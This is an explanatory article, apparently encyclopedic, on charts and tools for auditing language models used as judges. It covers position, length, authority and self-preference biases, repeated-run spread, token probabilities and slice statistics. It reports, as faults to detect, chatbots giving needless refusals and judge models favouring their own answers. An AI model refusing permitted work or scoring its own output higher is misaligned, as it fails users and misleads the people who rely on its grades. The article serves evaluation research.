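# Visual Tools for Inspecting Scores Given by Language Models

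## How language models score text and how the scores go wrong

Visual tools for inspecting language model scores are interactive charts and text displays that help people check the grades an AI system gives. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). These models are best known for writing, but people now also use them to grade essays, rate chatbot answers and pick the better of two replies. A model used this way is called a judge. People use judges' verdicts to rank competing AI systems on public tests, and developers use them as the reward signal when training new models, so a judge's faults can pass into the models it grades.

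People use language models to grade text mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this practice. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But it also often changed its verdict when two similar answers swapped places.

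### Two kinds of judge, two formats

A developer can train a judge or prompt one. To train one, the developer takes an existing language model, replaces its text output with a single number, and adjusts the model until better responses get higher numbers. The result is called a reward model and is mostly used to train other models. A newer, related kind of model, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each allowed answer (such as A 0.8, B 0.2) and no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight typed decision models with general language models. At the median, a judgment from a general model of 2026 cost 37 times as much and took six times as long as one from a typed decision model, mostly because it included a written explanation.

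Prompting needs no training. The user gives a general model such as Claude or GPT the text and a rubric (a list of criteria and a scale), and the model writes its verdict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to act as expert US physicians and score answers to clinical questions from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Anyone can change such a judge by editing a sentence in the prompt. Some developers also fine-tune models, such as Prometheus and JudgeLM, to write out their judgments, so prompted and trained judges overlap a little.

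Either kind of judge can work pointwise, giving one text a score on a scale, or pairwise, choosing the better of two texts. Comparing every pair among n texts takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 28 for eight texts and 4,950 for a hundred. A pointwise judge makes only n judgments, but as Zheng and colleagues pointed out, it may miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Most of the bias research uses the pairwise format, so there is less evidence about essay graders, which give single marks.

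### Bias, inconsistency and error

Suppose human graders give an essay 6 out of 10. A judge that also gives it 6, but gives it 8 whenever someone adds an invented citation, has a scoring bias. A judge that gives it 6 in one run and 8 in the next, with nothing changed, is inconsistent. A judge that gives it 8 every time, with or without the citation, shows neither fault but still scores the essay 2 points too high.

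Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, put the definition of bias into a formula. Let s(x) be the score that a judge gives to an input x, and let T be a change that preserves the facts and the logic of the answer, such as a new tone or a note about its author. An unbiased judge then satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E stands for the expected value, the average on which the scores would settle over many runs. Any significant gap between the two sides is bias. In pairwise scoring, the counterpart is that the same answer should win before and after the change.

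T is hard to get right because rewriting an answer in an angry tone may also make it less clear, which would justify a lower score. Xu and colleagues had people check that their rewrites for tone and length preserved the quality of the answers. Lukassen and colleagues used older rewrites and relied on the checks done by the people who made them, and they concede that some of the rewrites may change more than the tone.

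The formula uses averages because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and that randomness can pass for bias. Lukassen and colleagues subtract it. They send each original prompt twice and each altered prompt once, and then compute

excess = CR − RR

The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition, and the robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same after the change. If a judge keeps 91 of 100 verdicts on repetition and 85 of 100 after the change, nine of the 15 verdicts that differ after the change are noise, and the other six are the excess.

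A consistent judge is easily mistaken for a fair one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen gave almost the same judgments when retested, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the worst position bias of the 21. When every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge picks the first-placed answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points.

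Error needs an outside standard, usually human labels. Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with expert labels, Norman and colleagues found that the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of only 0.51. They put the gap down to chance, but chance cannot explain all of it: with three equally likely labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out the cases that humans called ties, and ties are probably where much of the disagreement sits.

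Bias and error often go together. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference on 60 to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped, but on 47 to 51%, close to chance, where it changed. A judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to surface features. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged a wrong math answer correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on a problem it could solve on its own. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

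### The known biases

The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues described three biases. To test for position bias, they generated two similar answers to each question and asked for a verdict in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. To test for length bias, they padded lists by repeating the items in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Some judges also seemed to rate their own answers higher, but there was too little data to confirm this.

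*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the list of biases to twelve with a test suite named CALM. Most of its tests make one controlled change, called a perturbation, and compare the verdicts before and after.

| Bias in CALM | What differs |
|---|---|
| Position | Two answers swap places |
| Verbosity | An answer gets longer but no better |
| Compassion fade | Model names such as GPT-4 replace neutral labels |
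| Bandwagon | A note claims that most people prefer one answer |
| Distraction | A note adds an irrelevant detail, such as a love of pasta |
| Fallacy oversight | The reasoning breaks but the final result stays |
| Authority | An answer gains an invented citation |
| Sentiment | The tone turns cheerful, sad, angry or fearful |
| Diversity | A note gives the answer's author a social identity |
| Chain of thought | The prompt asks the judge to solve the problem first |
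| Self-enhancement | The judge wrote one of the answers itself |
| Refinement awareness | A note presents the answer as a revised version |

The items on this list differ in kind. Fallacy oversight is the opposite of the others, because the judge fails to react to broken reasoning when it should. Chain of thought concerns the instructions more than the text.

Some of the early findings are now out of date. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the twelve tests on five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. Claimed majorities and famous model names no longer had an effect clearly above the study's threshold of 5 in 100 on any of the five models, but reactions to tone and citations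 had not weakened.

It is unclear whether invented citations make judges more or less likely to choose an answer. An invented citation on the better answer tended to make these judges less likely to choose it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested invented citations on the wrong answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only 78.8% of cases, compared with 95.4% when the cue was a majority opinion. But the two cues were tested on different questions, and the citation test also made the correct answers worse, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

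Language models still favor their own answers when they act as judges. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. To control for quality, they compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank the other seven judges gave it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This included the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. The physicians' review was unfinished, so the comparison relies on the other models' rankings, and a judge that disagrees with the rest could be right in any one case. But that is less likely to explain why all eight judges favored their own answers.

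The evidence on length is mixed. In the same experiment, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, and the current models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave padded answers lower scores. Longer medical answers may have done better because they contained more information, since completeness was one of the criteria, whereas padding adds only words.

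Training a model specifically to judge text does not eliminate bias. All eight typed decision models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 and the prompted judge Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both highly susceptible to several biases.

### From an average to a single case

Visual analytics lets a person explore data through linked interactive displays, where a selection in one display carries over to the others. A teacher checking an automatic essay grader might start with a bar chart of 5,000 scores and select the bar at 4. A second chart then shows the topics and lengths of only those essays. If one topic is especially common among the low scores, she can click on an essay and read the text, the score and the grader's explanation side by side. She has moved from an overview to a slice (a subset that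 shares some property) and then to a single case, and she can try another slice if her hunch was wrong.

An average can hide a scoring fault. If a cue raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the mean shift is zero. Something similar happened when Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on nine sets of questions. A note that an answer had been carefully revised raised scores by 0.41 to 1.15 points, depending on the set, while a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered them by 0.18 to 0.78 points. The mean shift across the study's seven favorable cues is about 0.07 points, which makes the model look almost unaffected by them. The effect of a single cue can also vary between question sets. Attributing an answer to someone from a negatively perceived group, such as an extremist, lowered its score by 0.55 points on grade-school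 math and by 2.03 points on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes.

Position bias cancels in the same way, because a lean toward the first answer on some questions offsets a lean toward the second on others. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the first-placed answer almost exactly half the time. On a different set of questions, Yin and colleagues found that the same model changed 12.6% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, though some of those changes may be noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of older models, reports significant position bias on 24 of 29 individual questions, even for a judge whose overall lean was too weak to detect.

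These effects also vary from case to case. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that a judge's consistency when two answers swap positions depends significantly on how much the answers differ in quality, so that difference is an obvious property to slice by. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges show less position and verbosity bias but still have some, and argues that every report on a judge should include slices and bias tests.

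### Outputs, internal numbers and written accounts

Visual tools can show three kinds of evidence about a score. Outputs are the model's scores and choices, including those from repeated runs and altered inputs. Internal numbers are what the model computes to produce them: the probability of each possible next token, the attention weights (how much one token draws on another) and the hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent a token at each layer of the network). The rationale is the explanation the model writes for its verdict.

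Users of a closed commercial model can collect as many outputs and rationales as their budget allows, but they cannot see its attention weights or hidden states. Some providers expose token probabilities, which can show, for instance, whether a judge model gave similar probabilities to a 6 and a 7. Most of the nine providers in the study by Norman and colleagues did not expose them, so the team had to postpone its analysis of judges' confidence. Xu and colleagues could measure GPT-4.1's scores as they did other models', but they read hidden states only in three models whose weights are public.

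Among trained judges, a reward model with public weights exposes all its internal numbers but writes no rationale. A typed decision model returns probabilities as its ordinary output, even through a commercial interface, so readers can see shifts that don't change the verdict. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the median model kept the same choice but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts.

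Rationales are the easiest of these to read and perhaps the easiest to believe. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review its own verdicts for bias toward authority. The review corrected 28 of the 106 cases the model had got wrong. When it failed, the model had typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labeled the verdict unbiased.

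## Reading score distributions and repeated runs

An inspection usually starts with the judge's scores, because anyone who can use the judge can collect them. Most of the charts are ordinary, but they can show only what the inspector has recorded.

### What to record

The most useful record is a table with one row per judgment. A text scored five times gets five rows, because saving only the average would lose any disagreement between the runs. Each row includes the score, the run number, the length and category of the text, and the versions of the judge and the prompt. In pairwise scoring, the judge scores every pair in both orders, and each row also includes which answer came first.

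The prompt version matters because new wording can shift all the scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tested judges on solutions to research-level math problems. Two alternative prompts changed the scale of the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the solutions. That test averaged scores over 64 runs per solution, and verdicts on close pairs change more easily. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

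Human reference scores are expensive, so an inspector rarely has them for every text. The people who supply them should score a random sample, because scoring only the cases that look suspicious will make the judge seem worse than it is.

### Inflation, harshness and bunching

In a histogram of scores, the height of each bar shows how many texts received that score. Plotting human scores for the same texts on the same axes shows whether the judge model inflates its scores, which shifts its bars to the right of the human ones, or is too harsh, which shifts them to the left. If the model's bars pile up on one or two values, its scores make texts of different quality hard to tell apart.

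*VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows smoothed histograms of the scores, from 1 to 5, that models gave to data charts. Crowdworkers rated each chart on six qualities, such as readability and color, and three experts reviewed their ratings. The table compares the scores from seven of the models with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means that a model's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the human ratings, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

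| Grader | Mean score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.13 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.02 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5 | 3.36 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o | 3.53 | 0.482 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.56 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.64 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.87 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.89 | 0.341 |

Six of the seven models gave inflated scores. The score distributions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also had sharp peaks near 4, so each of these models gave many charts almost the same score.

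Of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the mean score closest to the human mean, only 0.11 points too low, but the lowest correlation with human scores. Its average absolute error was 0.66 points, so its high and low errors must have largely canceled out. In one case, it gave 2.94 to a dashboard that humans rated 4.17 because of a single inconsistency in the data. GPT-4o's mean was 0.40 points too high, but it was much better at telling good charts from bad ones.

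Judges are not all biased in the same direction. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge configurations (combinations of a model, a prompt and other settings) with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant that the answer was usable without edits. The study found that 29 of the 33 configurations gave lower average scores than the workers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest, averaging 3.23 points below the workers. It rated only 3.0% of the answers usable, while the workers rated 61.1% usable. Only one worker rated each answer, so some of the workers' ratings may have been too lenient.

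A judge can also come close to the workers' mean score and still get the pass rate wrong. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers, but it passed 78.4% of the answers because its scores clustered near the passing mark. An inspector can catch this by comparing how much of each histogram lies to the right of a vertical line at the passing mark.

Some LLM judges use only a few of the scores available to them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade essays from the Thai bar exam in half-point steps. In the 15 scores that the study compared with other graders' scores, the model used only 3.5 and 7.5. Its mean over a larger set of 150 scores was 5.03, a mark it never gave. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so reading them alone would not have revealed the problem. Wide histogram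 bars can also hide it, so it helps to draw a separate bar for every score the scale allows.

Other judges avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), models scored clinical drawings from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave the top score to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5.

Entropy puts a number on how widely a judge spreads its verdicts:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

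where p is the share of verdicts with a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels. A judge that answers yes to everything has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that splits evenly between yes and no has an entropy of 1. The first of these judges would also pass any test of consistency, so *JudgeSense* (2026) checked entropy separately when it measured how 25 judges responded to rewording. The lowest value for any judge on any task was 0.881 bits, which rules out a total collapse onto one label.

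### Slices and scatter plots

A histogram of all the scores can blend several patterns, so the next step is to draw one for each slice. These should share the same axes and show percentages, because otherwise the largest slice will dominate. In the earlier example of the teacher with 5,000 essays, low scores on one topic could reflect bias in the judge or worse essays by students, so she needs human scores for that topic as well. If the judge scores that topic one point lower than the human graders do but agrees with them on the others, the difference is worth investigating.

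A judge's agreement with humans can vary between slices as much as its scores do. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small judge Llama 3 8B had a correlation with human ratings of 0.592 on factual questions but 0.026 on math. Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.506 on math but 0.154 on instruction following. A single overall correlation would hide how weakly each judge agreed with humans on some kinds of question.

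A scatter plot compares the judge's scores with human scores text by text. Each text is a dot, with the human score on the horizontal axis and the judge's on the vertical, and exact matches fall on the diagonal. Lyu and Thompson give an example of what the plot can show that a correlation doesn't. A worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but every dot lies four points below the diagonal. The worker would use three of the summaries as they are, while the judge would reject all five.

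When a judge avoids the ends of the scale, the dots form a band flatter than the diagonal, too high on the left and too low on the right. Errors in the human scores can also flatten the band, so a shallow slope alone doesn't prove that the judge caused it. In the study of clinical drawings, though, models trained on human scores stayed close to the diagonal when compared with the same reference scores, so errors in those scores are unlikely to explain the general models' flatter slopes.

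A related display shows a new text's score among scores that experts gave to other texts. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool with this display for engineers who train models to grade students' summaries of textbook sections. The tool works with two kinds of trained judge. Content judges score the main idea, details, cohesion and objective language, and Wording judges score paraphrasing and the use of language beyond the source. The training data consisted of 4,690 summaries of 101 source texts. Experts scored each summary on six criteria, and the engineers combined the results into a Content score and a Wording score, each expressed in standard deviations from the mean. A Content score of 0.4 is therefore 0.4 standard deviations above the average training summary.

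iScore's dashboard draws the training summaries as faint blue dots placed by their expert scores, with a histogram along each axis. A summary that the user is testing appears on top as a yellow dot. If the user edits it and scores it again, another numbered dot appears, and a dashed arrow shows which way the scores moved. Clicking on a blue dot opens that summary so that the user can have the judge score it. Other views mask parts of a summary or display attention weights.

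A yellow dot in the middle of the blue cloud means that the score is common, but it doesn't show that the score is right, because the blue dots are scores for other texts. Users can compare the judge directly with an expert by scoring one of the training summaries. But the judge learned from the expert's score for that summary, so it will probably agree with the expert more often on training summaries than on new texts.

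### Spread across repeated runs

To see inconsistency, an inspector can give each case its own row, plot the score from every run as a dot in that row, and sort the rows by how far the dots spread. For pairwise verdicts, *The Coin Flip Judge?* measures the spread with a flip rate:

FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

where N is the number of runs and the three counts are the wins for A, the wins for B and the ties. If A wins 43 of 50 runs, the flip rate is 14%.

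The study ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of similar answers. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the rate varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, while eight pairs exceeded 20% for each model and one reached 56%. A plot with sorted rows shows this variation clearly, because most rows are nearly all one color and a few are split down the middle. The study shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips may be due to position bias.

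In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each under identical conditions. On conversations from MT-Bench, the steadiest model, Qwen 3 32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When the models judged whether summaries contradicted their sources, taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off random sampling, so that the model always picks its most likely output, gave slightly lower accuracy than an average single run. The rows in the chart would then look perfectly steady even though the judge had not improved.

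The number of runs needed depends on the case. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and the least stable questions needed 15. The majority of all 50 is the judge's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong. Llama 3 8B, the judge that was nearly useless on math, gave identical scores in 97.3% of repeated evaluations, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen still agreed better with humans overall.

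### What averages hide

Combining the results from the two answer orders can hide a lot of information. Suppose a judge compares answers from systems A and B on 100 questions, once with A first and once with B first.

| | A wins when placed second | B wins when A is second |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins when placed first** | 42 | 24 |
| **B wins when A is first** | 6 | 28 |

A wins both times on 42 questions and B wins both times on 28. The answer shown first wins both times on 24 questions, and the answer shown second does on 6. A's win rate is therefore 66% when it comes first (42 + 24) and 48% when it comes second (42 + 6). The overall rate of 57% looks like a modest lead for A, but the judge's choice changed with the order on 30 of the 100 questions.

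Some of those contradictions could be random. If all of them were, the first-placed and second-placed answers should each win about 15 times. A split as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen by chance only about once in 700 times, so this judge almost certainly favors whichever answer comes first. Running the judge again with the answers in the same order would show how many of the contradictions are random.

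Averaging ratings can hide a contradiction in the same way. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool in which ratings run from +1.5 (A is much better) to −1.5 (B is much better). The final score is the average of repeated ratings, and a score between −0.3 and 0.3 counts as a tie. Suppose one pair of answers gets six ratings of 0, while another gets three of +1.5 and three of −1.5. Both average 0 and count as ties, even though the judge rated the first pair equal every time and strongly favored each answer in the second pair half the time. Plotting each rating as a dot would show this difference, and the tool lets users open the individual ratings.

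### Using the probabilities behind a score

Repeated runs are costly, and where a judge's token probabilities are available, a single call contains much of the same information. A bar chart of the probabilities for the allowed scores looks like a histogram of many runs, but it describes one case and one call. The average of this distribution is the expected score:

expected score = Σ s · p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of score s, rescaled so that the probabilities of all allowed scores add up to 1.

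Suppose a judge gives one essay probabilities of 0.05 for a 3, 0.50 for a 4 and 0.45 for a 5. For another essay, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The most likely score for both is 4, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. The equivalent of the expected score for a yes-or-no verdict is the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this figure as its baseline because a single sampled verdict discards most of the information needed to rank cases.

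Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average of the score distribution with the most likely score token across four models and several formats. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, its most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the averages were 72% accurate. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that probability-weighted scores usually do better than a single score.

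Expected scores can also reduce contradictions between a model's scores and its pairwise choices. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found such conflicts in 23.32% of cases with Llama 3.1 70B. Asking for scores on a finer scale and taking the expected value cut this to 14.89%. They also counted a conflict when a pair had equal scores but the pairwise comparison had a winner, so some of the improvement probably comes from having fewer ties.

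The same team found preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and similar contradictions involving ties. To reduce both, they added up each outcome's probability across the two answer orders and chose the outcome with the highest total. The share of answer groups with such a contradiction fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. However, anyone who saves only the combined verdict can't see where the two orders disagreed.

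A narrow score distribution from a single run can overstate how certain the score is. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring made its distribution much narrower. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on one test set, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning. Another run might produce different reasoning and a different score, so a judge that explains its reasoning first still needs repeated runs.

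A provider that shares these probabilities may not share all of them. *MORABLES* (2025) could get GPT-4o's probabilities from OpenAI for only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are enough for a 5-point scale but can leave out part of the distribution on a 100-point scale. Without probabilities, an inspector can approximate the expected score by averaging many sampled scores. Neither method corrects bias, so if a judge's scores are inflated, its expected scores will be too.

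### Small slices and false patterns

The more slices an inspector looks at, the more likely it is that one will look strange by chance. Small slices are the most misleading because a few unusual texts can move their average a long way. The standard error measures how far a slice's average typically falls from the true average for texts of that kind. For a slice of n texts with k runs each, it is

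SE = √(b²/n + w²/(nk))

where b is the standard deviation of the scores between texts and w is the standard deviation between runs on the same text.

In an invented slice of nine essays with b = 1.2 points and w = 0.5, one run per essay gives a standard error of 0.43 points, so a gap of half a point from the other essays could easily be chance. Ten runs per essay reduce the standard error only to 0.40, while 36 essays with one run each reduce it to 0.22. Repeated runs can only show how steady the judge is on these nine essays, which may not be typical.

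Looking at many slices also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) notes that ten such tests have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. An inspector who looks through charts for 20 topics makes similar comparisons by eye, usually without counting them.

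People are not good at allowing for this on their own. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people charts of artificial data whose true patterns the researchers knew. Over 60% of the insights participants reported were false. The study had only 28 participants, according to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021), and they had no financial reason to be cautious.

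Sarma and colleagues added payments for good decisions. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each with data from 20 stores in one sales region, and decided which regions were profitable. People who saw only the raw dots did worse than a statistical test that did not correct for multiple comparisons. People who saw intervals or probability curves did better than that test but worse than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. This is a good reason for someone inspecting a judge to draw an interval around the average of every slice and to apply a formal correction before reporting any slice as biased.

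Intervals also help readers interpret rankings. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 cases per task ten times. The resulting 95% intervals were about as wide as the gaps between neighboring models in the ranking, so the study recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

For small samples, the method of computing the interval matters. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated many methods and advises against the popular bootstrap, which resamples the data repeatedly, for fewer than 100 cases because its intervals were usually too narrow. Arawjo's program, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, and it draws intervals as bands that fade toward the edges so that readers don't treat the ends as sharp limits. Another safeguard is to look for patterns in half of the cases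 and test them on the other half.

None of these intervals accounts for the judge's bias. If a judge favors long answers and one system writes longer ones, scoring more cases will only make the false difference look more certain. Arawjo found that close agreement with human raters does not prevent this. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level that researchers often call almost perfect. One likely reason is that such a judge has little random error to mask a small, steady bias.

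The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human scores to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. In its simplest form,

corrected mean = judge's mean on all cases + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

If a judge averages 7.4 on 1,000 essays and scores 50 randomly chosen essays 0.9 points higher on average than people do, the corrected mean is 6.5. The interval around the corrected mean also has to reflect the uncertainty from having only 50 human scores. Here too, evalstats sets a minimum of 15.

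## Finding the cases, reasons and passages behind a score

If a judge marks essays 0.9 points too high on average, a teacher still needs to find out which essays it overrates and what in them leads to the extra marks. Researchers have built tools that break scores down into parts small enough to read, at finer and finer levels. LLM Comparator groups verdicts by case and by reason, Evalet rates the separate passages of a text, and ExCritique displays the small checks that add up to a score.

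### Cases and reasons

Developers at Google use LLM Comparator mostly to see whether a newly trained model, A, gives better answers than an older one, B. Both models answer the same few hundred or few thousand prompts, and a judge compares each pair of answers. It writes a rationale and then chooses one of seven verdicts, scored in half-point steps from +1.5 to −1.5. Each prompt's score is the average of repeated ratings, half of them made with the answers in the opposite order.

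Kahng and colleagues later lowered the threshold for a win from 0.3 to 0.25 and let users change it. With six ratings per prompt, the new value gives the same winners, because an average of six half-point ratings can't fall between 0.25 and 0.33. But lowering the threshold to 0.1 would turn a score of 0.17 from a tie into a win. If A's lead depends on the threshold, it comes from prompts where neither response was clearly better.

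One chart shows the average score and win rate for each category of prompt, such as coding or email writing, with 95% intervals. Clicking a category filters a table of the individual prompts and answers, so a user can read the texts that produced a surprising win rate. Clicking a score opens the separate ratings and rationales. The data also include the order of the answers in each run. If four of six ratings favor answer A, but A won all three runs in which it came first and only one of the three in which it came second, position bias may well explain the result, although six ratings are too few to be sure.

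Another panel groups the judge's reasons. A second language model first condenses the rationales for each prompt into short bullets, such as "is more concise". It then reads a sample of 200 bullets and writes three to five labels for the themes it finds. The software converts every bullet and label into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares them:

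similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u is the embedding of a bullet and v that of a label. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A bullet joins every label for which the similarity exceeds a threshold of about 0.8, so it can have several labels or none. The model then writes new labels for the leftover bullets, and the process repeats until there are ten labels, with near-duplicates removed along the way.

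Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so "provides more creative text" could end up in the same group as "provides more detailed text". To reduce this problem, the software has a model paraphrase each bullet three times and averages the three embeddings.

The panel shows how many times A and B each won for the reason beside each label. If "is more detailed" appears far more often among A's wins than among B's, an inspector might suspect length bias and compare the lengths of the answers. The labels describe only what the judge wrote, which may not be what produced its verdicts.

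The panel also leaves some reasons out. When four of six ratings favor A, the model summarizes only those four rationales, so the arguments for B never appear as bullets. This makes the judge look more consistent than it is, especially on prompts where its runs disagreed.

Users can compare the judge's reasons with phrase counts. The tool lists phrases of up to five words that are much more common in one model's answers. In one example, "Here's an example" appeared 60 times in A's answers and five times in B's. Users can also count words or search for a pattern such as a bulleted list. If the judge keeps calling B "more organized", a user can check whether B just writes more lists. The tool computes these counts without a language model, so the judge's mistakes don't affect them.

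Kahng and colleagues tested the grouping on verdicts about ten pairs of chatbots. Checking every match between a reason and a label by hand would have taken too long, so they used an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Its results agreed with human judgments on 91% of 800 matches. The overlap between its matches and the tool's was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. K-means, a standard clustering method, scored 0.19, mainly because it puts each reason in exactly one group.

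But only 43% of the reasons fitted any of the ten labels. The true share may be higher, because the researchers set the entailment model to accept only clear matches. Even so, a chart of the ten main reasons may leave out about half of the reasons the judge gave.

### How people used the tool

Kahng and colleagues report that over 400 people used the tool in its first three months, analyzing more than 1,000 comparisons. After five months it had over 1,000 users, though only about 280 had analyzed three or more comparisons. These numbers are evidence of demand for such a tool, but not that it improved anyone's judgment.

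The team also watched six engineers, researchers and data scientists at Google use it. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each analyzed a comparison they had recently run while thinking aloud. One participant sorted the table by score and read the cases where their own model had done worst, which they considered essential because the judge is not always right.

Another participant hid the scores, read the answers and predicted what score the judge had given each one. This is a good habit, because someone who has already seen a score can easily find reasons to agree with it. It can be done in a spreadsheet, and each wrong prediction shows a case worth checking. But only one person tried it, and the study doesn't report how often the predictions were right.

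Three participants began with faults they already knew about, such as needless refusals. One searched for phrases like "I'm sorry", then noticed a group of reasons labeled "Avoids harmful content". When the participant filtered by that group, the phrase counts showed "I'm sorry" and other phrases the participant had been searching for one at a time.

The sixth participant noticed a category with an unusually high win rate, followed a reason about conciseness and counted the words in the answers. Several answers were irrelevant and only one or two words long. The study doesn't report whether those answers won, but if the judge preferred them for being concise, that would be a serious fault.

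The participants were mainly looking for problems in their chatbots and checked the judge along the way. The study had no planted errors in the verdicts and no second tool for comparison, so it can't show whether people catch more of a judge's mistakes with LLM Comparator than with a spreadsheet. In a later survey, 18 of 26 users said they often or always spent time reading individual prompts and answers, so the charts had not replaced reading.

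### Rating separate passages

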